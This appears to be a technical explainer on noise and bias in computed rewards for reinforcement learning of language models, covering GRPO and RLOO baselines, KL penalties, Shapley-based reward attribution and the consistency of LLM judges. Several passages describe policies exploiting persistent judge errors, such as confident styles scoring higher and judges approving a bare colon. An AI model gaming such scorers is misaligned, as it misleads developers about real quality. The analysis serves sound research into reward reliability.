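# Approximation noise in computed rewards and its effects on language model policies

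## What is approximation noise in a computed reward?

Approximation noise is the difference between the reward that training code computes and the reward the developers intended. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) that grades the action, and shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the aim as choosing a policy, or rule for picking actions, that maximises the expected sum of these rewards. Developers apply such methods to language models after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to make its answers more accurate or more useful. Arithmetic answers are easy to grade, but for most of what people want from a language model nobody can look up the grade, so the training code has to approximate it. Some of the resulting noise changes each time the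 code scores the same answer, but the rest recurs every time, and a model in training can learn to exploit this recurring part.

### One step of training

Training runs in a loop. The code picks a prompt x from a dataset, and the language model generates a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, written π. It assigns every possible response a probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response sampled during training is called a rollout. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward r(x, y), and an update to the model's parameters θ makes rollouts with high rewards more probable. The updated policy generates the next rollouts, so earlier rewards affect which responses are scored later.

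The update follows the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which a small change of θ raises the average reward fastest. Nobody can compute that average exactly, since the number of possible responses is astronomically large, but the policy-gradient formula turns its gradient into something that rollouts can estimate:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J(θ) is the expected reward, and E is an average over prompts and over rollouts from the current policy. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that most increases the log-probability of response y, so each rollout contributes a step in that direction, scaled by its reward. The REINFORCE algorithm applies this formula directly. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that REINFORCE suits language models well if one treats the whole response as a single action, because the reward arrives only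 at the end. In their experiments it beat Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the more elaborate method that was then standard, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

Note that the reward enters the formula as a bare multiplier. An undeserved 0.2 pulls exactly as hard as a deserved 0.2.

### Baselines and advantages

Raw rewards make for erratic updates. If all scores lie between 0.6 and 0.8, the formula pushes up every rollout in the batch, bad ones included, and only the small differences between the pushes carry information. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, typically some estimate of the average reward for that prompt. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged so long as b does not depend on the sampled response:

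E[ b · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all responses, and the last step holds because the probabilities add up to one for every θ. The advantage, r − b, is how much better a rollout did than the baseline.

Current methods get the baseline from a group of G rollouts for the same prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts from each reward the mean of the other G − 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in order to avoid training a second model as a baseline, subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

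Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO gives the first an advantage of 1 and the others −1/3 each. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 instead gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are three quarters of the RLOO values. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation, about 0.43, to get 1.73 and −0.58.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards or by response length. Its advantages equal RLOO's up to the constant factor G/(G − 1), which the learning rate can absorb. Both methods' advantages are linear in the rewards, so an error added to one reward shifts them by an amount that does not depend on the other rewards. In standard GRPO the shift does depend on the other rewards, because the error also changes the standard deviation. *Uncalibrated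 Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) classifies standard GRPO's gradient estimate as biased even when the rewards are exact. It classifies RLOO's estimate as unbiased, and that of GRPO without the standard deviation division as proportional to an unbiased one.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

Many training runs add a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses, times a coefficient β. The objective becomes expected reward minus β times this divergence. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the policy that maximises it, when every distribution over responses is available:

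π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by β. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 0.1, and 7.4 times as likely when β = 0.05. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, an error in the reward is false evidence, and a smaller β gives it more weight.

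Actual training only approaches this optimum, and some training runs drop the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, whereas *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets β to zero. It argues that the penalty helps with a learned reward model by keeping the policy near responses the model scores accurately, but is unnecessary with a rule-based verifier (a program that marks answers right or wrong), whose accuracy isn't limited to such responses. This argument is persuasive only to the extent that the verifier's mistakes are harmless.

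### Three parts of a computed reward

Let q(x, y) be the intended reward of a response, and let k number the separate runs of the scoring procedure. The computed reward is then

r(x, y; k) = q(x, y) + d(x, y) + ε(x, y; k)

The last term, ε, is resampled noise. It takes a new value each time a response is scored and averages to zero for each response. The middle term, d, is the persistent error: the difference between the intended reward and the average score the procedure would reach if it scored the response endlessly. Any score with a finite average can be split this way. A fully deterministic judge model has no resampled noise, so all its error is persistent. The policy can exploit d when d has the same sign for many similar responses, such as those that open with a confident phrase. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites judge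 models that attackers could get to approve a response consisting only of a colon.

The intended reward, q, is hard to specify. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that imperfect rewards are largely unavoidable because developers can rarely write down exactly the behaviour they want. Even in mathematics, defining q involves a choice. Gupta and Joshi point out that rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a verifier error if the developers meant to reward valid reasoning, but not if they cared only about the answer. A non-zero d is also not always harmful. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that wrong rewards on responses the initial policy hardly ever produces have a negligible effect.

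A hypothetical example shows how the two error terms appear to an outside observer. A judge scores response A five times, and then response B, which is written in the same confident style.

| | Five scores | Mean | Intended reward | Mean minus intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.72, 0.64, 0.70, 0.75, 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Response B | 0.61, 0.57, 0.63, 0.58, 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

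The spread within each row is resampled noise, which a developer can measure by repeating the scoring. Averaging m independent reward samples divides the standard deviation of this noise by √m. For response A the standard deviation is about 0.04, so the mean of five scores has a standard error of about 0.02. Averaging does not reduce the 0.20 error in the last column. That error can't be detected from the scores alone, because they are equally consistent with an intended reward of 0.70 and a perfectly fair judge. Detecting it requires the fourth column, which a developer does not have during training.

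Response B shows that the error recurs. If a plainly written response C deserves 0.60 and gets 0.60, the judge ranks it below A no matter how many times it scores them. In the KL-regularised optimal policy with β = 0.1, the style bonus alone makes the ratio of A's probability to C's about 7.4 times what it should be.

If a verifier that judges responses right or wrong flips its verdict at random one time in ten, correct responses average 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.1, so the error does not average to zero for either. Strictly, this displacement belongs to d, but it depends only on correctness, so a wrong response cannot gain from it by changing style. It shrinks the gap between right and wrong from 1 to 0.8. The reduced gap is Youden's index (J), the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is convenient to treat the compressed score as the signal and the remaining fluctuation as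 resampled noise. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction. They call an error random if, given the intended reward, it is independent of prompt and response, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as a format or a keyword.

### Errors that a group shares

RLOO and GRPO compare rollouts with one another, so it also matters whether the errors within a group are correlated. Suppose a judge scores every rollout for one prompt 0.2 too high. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become 1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, but the advantages don't change because the baseline also rises by 0.2. Errors that are independent across rollouts don't cancel when the baseline is subtracted, so they change the advantages. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies independent noise, flipping the verdict on each of eight rollouts separately.

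Not every shared error cancels, though. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code and flipped some results of the unit tests, the small checks a program has to pass. They varied whether a flip affected one rollout or the whole group, and one test or all of them. When a flip inverts every result in a group, each reward r becomes 1 − r and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, or 0.8 times at p = 0.1.

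Shared and independent noise can each be resampled or persistent. A judge prompt that lists its criteria in a random order, drawn once for the whole group, produces noise that is shared and resampled. A judge that is always too strict on one prompt makes an error that is shared and persistent. Plesner and colleagues redrew their flips each time a prompt recurred, and they note that their controlled experiments do not model "persistent verifier blind spots". Real verifiers' errors are probably partly shared. Gupta and Joshi report one measurement in which failures within groups of eight rollouts had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 would mean unrelated failures and 1 complete agreement. Part of that correlation may reflect how hard each prompt was.

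### Corrupted rewards before language models

Researchers studied wrong rewards well before anyone trained language models on them at scale. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguished the true reward from the observed reward and related the two by a corruption function that can vary by state. In their example of a misspecified reward, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race. They noted that most reinforcement learning methods tolerate a noisy reward, but that corruption is harder to handle because the observed reward may be wrong on average.

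They also proved that the problem has no good solution without assumptions about the corruption. Regret is the true reward that a policy forgoes compared with the best policy in hindsight, and every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which the true reward is one minus the original and the corruption reverses that change. Both worlds produce identical observations, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. The table above shows the same difficulty, since a biased judge and a fair one produce the same ten scores.

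Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, obtained a stronger result by making stronger assumptions. In their main setting, rewards flip at fixed rates that do not depend on the situation, so a table of these rates, called the confusion matrix, fully describes the error. If the rates are known, each observed reward can be replaced by a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. For example, if rewards flip one time in ten in both directions, an observed 1 becomes 1.125 and an observed 0 becomes −0.125. A true 1 then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. The correction increases variance, and it does not remove errors that depend on style, because fixed rates do not describe them. When the rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated observations, but this requires the true reward to be deterministic, because otherwise randomness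 in the reward cannot be distinguished from randomness in the error.

### Where computed rewards come from

Sampled attributions divide a response's score among its parts, so that training can credit the parts responsible for the score. *SCAR* (2025) does this with Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A part's Shapley value is its contribution to the score, averaged over all orders in which the parts could be added. With 20 parts, an exact calculation requires evaluating more than a million subsets, so practical methods evaluate a small random sample of them, which adds resampled noise.

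A stochastic judge is a language model that scores responses by sampling its output, so the same response can get different scores on different calls. Its bias toward certain styles or formats persists across calls.

Reward ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, each trained on human preference data to score responses. The members normally stay fixed, so the same response always gets the same combined score, and the error in that score is persistent. Averaging reduces the errors specific to individual members but not the errors they share, so its benefit depends on how much the members differ. Judge models, at least, seem to differ little. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide only about two independent votes.

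## How large is the error in sampled attributions and judge scores?

A reward model gives one number for a whole response, so training pushes every token in the same direction, including the harmful ones. Sampled attributions avoid this by giving each part of the response its own reward, but they add noise, as stochastic judges do. Repeating the sampling or judging makes it possible to estimate the random error and reduce it, but the error that repetition doesn't remove can be larger than the random error.

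### The Shapley value

Suppose a response consists of N segments, and let v(S) be the score of a text that contains only the segments in the set S. In this notation the Shapley value of segment i, its average contribution over all N! orders, is

φᵢ = (1 / N!) · Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

The sum runs over the orderings, and P is the set of segments that come before i. An ordering determines when the calculation adds each segment, but the segments keep their places in the text. The classical reason for using this average, given in *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025), is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once. The conditions are that the shares add up to the total, segments with identical effects get identical shares, a segment that never changes the score gets nothing, and adding two scoring functions adds their shares.

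Take a response with segments A, B and C. Alone they score v(A) = 2, v(B) = 0 and v(C) = 1. In pairs they score v(AB) = 6, v(AC) = 3 and v(BC) = 1. The full response scores 7 and an empty one 0. The six orderings give these contributions:

| Ordering | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
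| C, A, B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

A might be a claim and B the evidence for it. Alone, A is worth 2 and B is worth 0, but together they are worth 6. The extra 4 points go to whichever of the two is added second, so averaging over all orders splits them equally. C adds 1 whatever else is present.

### How SCAR turns shares into rewards

*SCAR* uses this calculation in training with a reward model. The code first splits a finished response into units. In very short responses, each token can be a unit. In medium-length ones, a parser groups tokens into phrases and clauses, and in long ones, each sentence is a unit.

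The reward model then scores partial versions of the response. To compute v(S), the code keeps the units in S in place and replaces the others with blank spaces. Ideally, v(S) would be the expected reward when the policy rewrites the missing units, and the paper presents the blanks as a practical approximation.

Next the code approximates the shares by Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who come in groups, here taken from a tree built over the units. It evaluates combinations of units within a group but adds or removes other groups only whole, so for N units the number of reward-model calls grows with N² instead of 2ᴺ.

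Finally, each unit's share becomes a reward at the token that completes the unit. A weight α blends these payments with the ordinary reward at the end of the response:

reward at step t = KL term + α · (share of the unit that ends at t) + (1 − α) · (full score, if t is the last step)

The experiments used α = 1 for summarisation and 0.8 for the other two tasks. All of them trained with PPO. The comparison methods were an ordinary reward at the end, a uniform split over all tokens, and a split according to the reward model's attention weights. Average test rewards over five random seeds included these:

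| Task | Policy | Reward at the end | Uniform split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These numbers come from the reward that training maximised, so they don't distinguish better responses from a policy that only exploited the reward model's flaws. The judged comparisons are better evidence, and their margins are smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the method's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers 56.3% of the time. The figures were 60.3% and 54.9% against the attention-based split.

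The extra reward-model calls take a lot of compute. On one A100 GPU, 1,000 steps of summarisation training took 48 hours with tokens as units and 7 hours with phrases. The two reward curves looked alike, though the token version needed too much compute to run more than once. For the same GPU time, the phrase version reached higher rewards than the baselines, while the token version reached lower rewards than the attention-based split.

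The Owen calculation, as described, draws no random orderings. It returns the same shares every time for a given response and grouping, so repeating it doesn't reduce any difference from the Shapley values. In the three-segment example there is no difference, because A arrives before B in half of the permitted orderings under any grouping. But suppose the response earns 3 further points when all three segments are present, so that v(ABC) = 10. The Shapley values for A, B and C are then 5, 3 and 2, while the Owen values with A and B in one group are 4.75, 2.75 and 2.5. *SCAR* compares the Owen calculation with other reward schemes but not with exact Shapley values, so its experiments don't measure this error.

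### Noise from random orderings

The usual alternative is to draw orderings at random and average the contributions. One ordering needs at most N evaluations and yields a contribution for every segment. In the original example, with a total of 7, a single random ordering gives A either 2 or 6, with equal probability. The mean is A's exact value, 4, but the standard deviation is 2, half of that value. Averaging sixteen independent orderings reduces the standard deviation to 2/√16 = 0.5.

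B's error is always equal and opposite to A's. In any ordering, each contribution starts from the score where the last one stopped, so the contributions add up to v(all) − v(empty). *SHAP-IQ* (2023) points out that sampling therefore keeps the sum exact. The noise moves credit between segments without changing the response's total reward, so it would not affect an algorithm that uses only the total, such as GRPO with one reward per response.

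One well-chosen pair of orderings takes less computation than sixteen orderings. If the code follows each ordering with its reverse, A arrives once before B and once after, so it receives 2 and then 6, which average to exactly 4. This technique, called antithetic sampling, pairs each draw with one whose error tends to have the opposite sign. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that any ordering and its reverse together give the exact Shapley values whenever the score contains no interactions among more than two players. Here the pair A, B, C and C, B, A requires five evaluations, compared with seven for the full calculation, and the saving grows quickly with N.

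Interactions in real text are probably not all pairwise, since an argument may need every one of its premises. With the 3-point bonus from above, the same pair of orderings gives A, B and C 5.5, 2 and 2.5 instead of the exact 5, 3 and 2. The bonus goes to whichever segment is added last, and B gets none of it because it is in the middle of both orderings. Pairing still reduces the standard deviation of A's estimate to 0.71 over randomly drawn pairs, compared with 2.24 for two independent orderings.

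Mayer and Wüthrich extend this result by showing that if the larger interactions involve only some of the players, and those players do not interact with the rest, the paired estimate stays exact for the rest. The result can also be used to test for larger interactions. If a deterministic scoring function gives different shares for two different pairs of orderings, some interaction must involve at least three segments.

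### How many evaluations an estimate needs

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, derived guarantees that hold for any finite number of orderings. Earlier work had relied on the central limit theorem, which is exact only as the number goes to infinity. Let m be the number of orderings, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated probability of exceeding it. If the variance σ² of a segment's contribution is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives

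m ≥ σ² / (δ ε²)

If only the range r of the contribution is known, Hoeffding's inequality gives

m ≥ r² · ln(2/δ) / (2 ε²)

For segment A, both σ² and r equal 4. Keeping the error below 1 with 95% confidence takes 80 orderings by the first formula and 30 by the second, but with 16 orderings the error exceeds 1 only about 2% of the time. The formulas are loose because they must hold for every distribution with the same variance or range. Under both formulas, halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

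A bound for all the shares together is looser still. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) considers the length of the whole error vector and arrives at

m ≥ (2 r² N / ε²) · ln(2N/δ)

where r is now the range of the score itself. For the example (r = 7, N = 3, ε = 1, δ = 0.05) that comes to 1,408 orderings, although only six different ones exist. What the formula does convey is the growth. The number of orderings rises slightly faster than N, each ordering takes up to N evaluations, and so the total rises slightly faster than N².

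KernelSHAP, a popular method for explaining model predictions, gets more information from each evaluation because every sampled score helps estimate all N shares. It treats the shares as the coefficients of a regression that predicts v(S) from the segments in S, with the constraint that the shares add up to the total. A subset of size s gets the weight 1 / [C(N, s) · s · (N − s)], where C(N, s) is the number of subsets of that size, so very small and very large subsets count most. A regression over all subsets returns the exact Shapley values, but KernelSHAP runs it on a random sample of subsets.

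This estimator is not strictly unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich observe that the sampled subsets sometimes leave the regression without a unique solution, in which case the estimate has no well-defined average. They also prove that the error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size, and in their four-player example the average error was negligible. In practice, the error can be treated as noise that is redrawn with each estimate, but only permutation sampling makes it average exactly zero.

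*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which changes how KernelSHAP picks its subsets. It draws a size uniformly between 1 and N − 1, then a random subset of that size. With on the order of N log N + N/ε evaluations (for a fixed failure probability), the regression's squared error is within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible. This implies a bound on the error in the shares themselves, which is weaker when the segments interact more, because a sum of separate contributions then fits the score less well. In experiments, the error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software library. Musco and Witter mention that later work has also given KernelSHAP finite-sample guarantees.

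Pairing each subset with its complement works here too. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why: the paired estimates are identical to those from a larger regression that includes a term for every pair of players. In a ten-player example of Mayer and Wüthrich's, paired orderings gave smaller errors per sample than paired KernelSHAP, but each sample took 20 evaluations instead of 2. After adjusting for this difference, they found that paired KernelSHAP had the smaller errors.

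### Scores for texts with holes in them

All these guarantees concern the distance to the Shapley values of the scoring function that the code actually uses. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the choice of passages for a model's context, adds the error of the scoring function itself:

|estimated share − true share| ≤ B · √(2 ln(2N/δ) / m) + 2 · ε_approx

B limits the size of a single contribution, and ε_approx is the largest error the scoring function makes on any subset. Sampling more orderings reduces the first term toward zero but doesn't change the second.

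The second term is serious in training because reward models learn from complete responses, while attribution uses their scores for fragments. In the thesis proposal *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025), a co-author of SCAR, argues that earlier methods produce inaccurate rewards because partial sequences lie outside the reward model's training distribution. The proposal presents SCAR as a solution. It is unclear why, since SCAR also computes its shares from scores of partial texts, and these have blanks in the middle. *SCAR* lists the assumption that reward models can score partial sequences among its limitations, and adds that it may fail for rule-based rewards that check only a final answer, as in mathematics.

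Suppose the reward model scores B alone at 3 instead of 0, but scores everything else in the original example correctly. The exact Shapley values are then 3.5, 3 and 0.5 instead of 4, 2 and 1. Sampling more orderings won't remove the extra point given to B. The sum is still 7 because the reward model scored the complete text correctly. If it overrates similar sentences whenever they stand alone, the misplaced credit will recur across responses.

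### Shares that depend on later tokens

A second problem would remain even if the reward model scored every fragment perfectly. Policy-gradient methods usually credit a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. Leaving out earlier rewards does not bias the gradient in ordinary reinforcement learning. They are already fixed when the policy picks the token, so their product with ∇ log π averages to zero, as a baseline's does.

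Shapley shares do not meet this condition. The share that the code assigns at the end of segment A averages A's contribution over subsets that include later segments, so it depends on text the policy has not yet written. The policy's choice of a later segment B therefore changes the reward for A, and an update that ignores past rewards misses this change.

*SCAR* proves that a policy is optimal under the new rewards exactly when it is optimal under the original one. For every response, the shares add up to the full score, so each policy has the same expected total reward under both schemes. This holds even for shares from a random ordering, since those also add up to the full score. The theorem covers only the objective, so it does not rule out harm from an update that drops part of the total.

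A small example shows that the two can come apart. The policy has written A and can continue with B or with an alternative B′. As before, v(A) = 2, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 6. For the alternative, let v(B′) = 3 and v(AB′) = 5. The exact shares are:

| Continuation | Share of A | Share of the continuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B′ | 2 | 3 | 5 |

B makes the better response. An update that counts only the rewards from the second segment onwards scores B at 2 and B′ at 3, so it pushes the policy towards B′. Mixing in the ordinary reward at α = 0.8 changes the scores to 2.8 and 3.4, which still favours B′. B scores higher only when α is below 0.5.

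The paper's appendix relies on potential-based reward shaping, a classical result that extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged if each equals the change in some function of the current state. Shapley shares don't meet this condition because they depend on more than the text so far. Rewards assigned in reading order do meet it: if A gets v(A) = 2 and the continuation gets whatever value it adds, B gets 4 and B′ gets 3, so the update correctly favors B. However, B then gets all the credit for its interaction with A, and the Shapley average is meant to avoid that kind of arbitrary split.

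If every token were credited with the response's whole total, a simple policy-gradient method would train exactly as it does on the ordinary reward, however the total was divided into shares. So the shares make a difference in such a method only because the update ignores past rewards, which also causes the bias. The gains on three tasks suggest that the bias did not dominate there, but the experiments do not separate its effect from the benefit of more detailed feedback.

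### Scoring the same response fifty times

So far, v has always given the same text the same score. If a stochastic judge replaces the reward model, the total varies from call to call, and pairing an ordering with its reverse no longer gives exact shares. If each call has an independent error with standard deviation σ, A's share from the pair A, B, C and C, B, A has a standard deviation of 0.87σ. The direct way to measure σ is to score the same text repeatedly.

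Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. Both are small OpenAI models that are now well behind the frontier. For each of 29 tasks, each judge picked the better of two responses 50 times and also scored each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Both judges ran at the default temperature of 1, a setting that controls how randomly a model samples its output.

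On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same pair. This flip rate averaged 2.9% on fourteen tasks and 23.6% on the other fifteen, which included coding, writing and reasoning. The highest rate was 56%, and a rate above 50% was possible because ties were allowed.

Two features of the design raise the figure. Yagubyan chose response pairs of similar quality, and the code shuffled the order of the two responses between trials, so a judge that favours whichever comes first would look inconsistent. With a fixed order, that preference would have produced stable verdicts, making the error persistent.

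For training, the scores matter more than the verdicts. When a judge scored the same response repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. The mean scores of the two responses to a task differed by less than that, on average by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If two responses' mean scores differ by 0.36 points and the errors are roughly normal, scoring each response once puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

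### Intraclass correlation and its limits

Yagubyan also reports intraclass correlations, 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. In its simplest form the statistic is

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance within a response)

The coefficient is 1 if repeated scores always agree, and 0 if two scores of one response are no more alike than scores of different responses. A value of 0.58 means 42% of the variance in single scores is noise. The paper's pooled estimate for the two judges is 44.7%, more than either coefficient implies, so the calculations must differ somewhat. Gupta and Joshi's 0.53 for verifier failures is the same statistic, computed over rollouts for one prompt instead of repeated scores of one response.

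The coefficient depends on how much the responses differ as well as on how noisy the judge is. Yagubyan's pooled figures correspond to a variance of 0.36 within responses and 0.44 between them, which gives a coefficient of 0.55. With the same judge noise, the coefficient would have been 0.83 if the responses had been twice as spread out, and 0.24 if they had been half as spread out. Rollouts that one policy generates for one prompt may well be more alike than the responses in a benchmark, in which case the benchmark coefficient overstates how well the judge can rank them.

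*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect for KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked constructed science answers against ten-item checklists with known correct verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at the measured 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

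Zhu objects on these grounds to Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), who tested seven judges on slightly altered prompts in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They interpret reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to ...". The objection seems right. They measure reliability by dividing the variance of estimated quality across the scored samples by the sum of that variance and the estimation uncertainty. The same judge could therefore pass on a varied set of samples and fail on a uniform one.

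Zhu learned far more from the correct verdicts, which showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. These rates give a Youden's index of about 0.90, and almost all the errors were lenient.

An intraclass correlation doesn't detect persistent error either. The hypothetical judge that overrated two confident responses by 0.20 each has a coefficient of about 0.8, and a perfectly fair judge with the same scatter would have the same coefficient. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a real case in which two small local judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of the responses with the first judge and 92.3% with the second. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340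 with the mean rating of nine people, and were on average 23 and 10 points too high. The responses came from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, so they were much weaker than the ones judges normally score in training.

### What repetition leaves in place

The largest of these studies is a pre-registered audit of essay scoring. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges from four providers score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each at temperature 0.7. Because every judge scored every essay, the variance divides cleanly into sources. The main ones were:

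| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 13,716 | 117 |
| Overall severity of the judge | 4,048 | 64 |
| A judge's departures on particular essays | 3,471 | 59 |
| Repeated scoring by the same judge | 1,877 | 43 |

Variation between repeated calls is the smallest error listed. Nine of the twelve judges met a conventional standard of consistency with a single call, and the other three needed two. The judges agreed much less closely with human scores, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. On three of four sets of English essays rated by two trained people, even the best judge was less accurate than a second human rater. Sunkavalli concludes that repeating the calls makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

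The effect of this bias on training depends on its form. The twelve judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, but a constant offset cancels when RLOO or GRPO subtracts the group's mean, provided one judge scores the whole group. The judge must also stay the same, since the change from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next lowered scores by 133 points. A judge's departures from its average offset on particular essays don't cancel. Their standard deviation of 59 points already exceeds the repeat noise, and averaging four calls per essay reduces the noise to 22 points without reducing the 59. Any errors that all twelve judges share would add to this, since this entry measures only how the judges differ from one another.

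The audit's calibration test is consistent with this. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, lowered the typical error from 191 to 160 points. Most of the error was therefore not a constant offset, although part of it comes from errors in the human scores. On two of the four English sets, the judges were relatively harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. This narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad responses, and subtracting an average offset does not restore it.

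Much of the repeat noise came from the temperature setting. When Sunkavalli rescored some of the essays at temperature 0, the repeat variance fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge, and average severity moved by no more than 9 points. These judges answered within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring, so judges that write out their reasoning may behave differently. In Yagubyan's study, temperature 0 lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers. If the code still shuffled the responses, a preference for one position could also explain some of them.

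However, a lower temperature does not make a judge more accurate. Suppose a judge gives one response a 7 with probability 0.55 and an 8 with probability 0.45, and gives another response the same two scores with the probabilities reversed. The mean scores are 7.45 and 7.55, and averaging many calls would recover this difference of 0.1. At temperature 0 the judge returns its most probable score, so the first response always gets 7 and the second always gets 8. This replaces the resampling noise with a persistent error, because the measured difference is now always 1 point instead of 0.1.

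## Does noise that averages to zero change what the policy learns?

Running a judge at temperature 0 replaces random noise with a persistent error, which can be worse. Noise that averages to zero for each response doesn't change the average direction of training. It only makes each step less reliable, so training needs more rollouts to make the same progress. Verdicts that flip at random also narrow the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which slows learning and, if there is a KL penalty, also lowers the accuracy at which learning stops.

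### The expected gradient

Take one rollout y for a prompt x, and write s for ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes y more probable. Suppose the code scores y m times and uses the mean score, which contains the averaged noise ε̄. The rollout then contributes (q + d + ε̄) · s to the gradient estimate. Once the response is fixed, q, d and s are fixed too, and only the noise varies:

E[ (q + d + ε̄) · s | x, y ] = (q + d) · s

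Averaging over prompts and responses gives the gradient that training would follow if every score were exactly q + d, which includes the persistent error d but not the resampled noise. Because this holds for every θ, training maximises the same function with or without the resampled noise.

For noise to leave the average update unchanged, it has to average to zero for each response separately. A judge that overrates confident responses by 0.2 and underrates plain ones by 0.2 can average zero error over a batch but still push the policy towards confidence. The update must also be linear in the reward, as it is in REINFORCE, RLOO and Dr. GRPO but not in standard GRPO. With the linear methods, the errors within a group can be correlated, since correlations don't affect the average of a sum.

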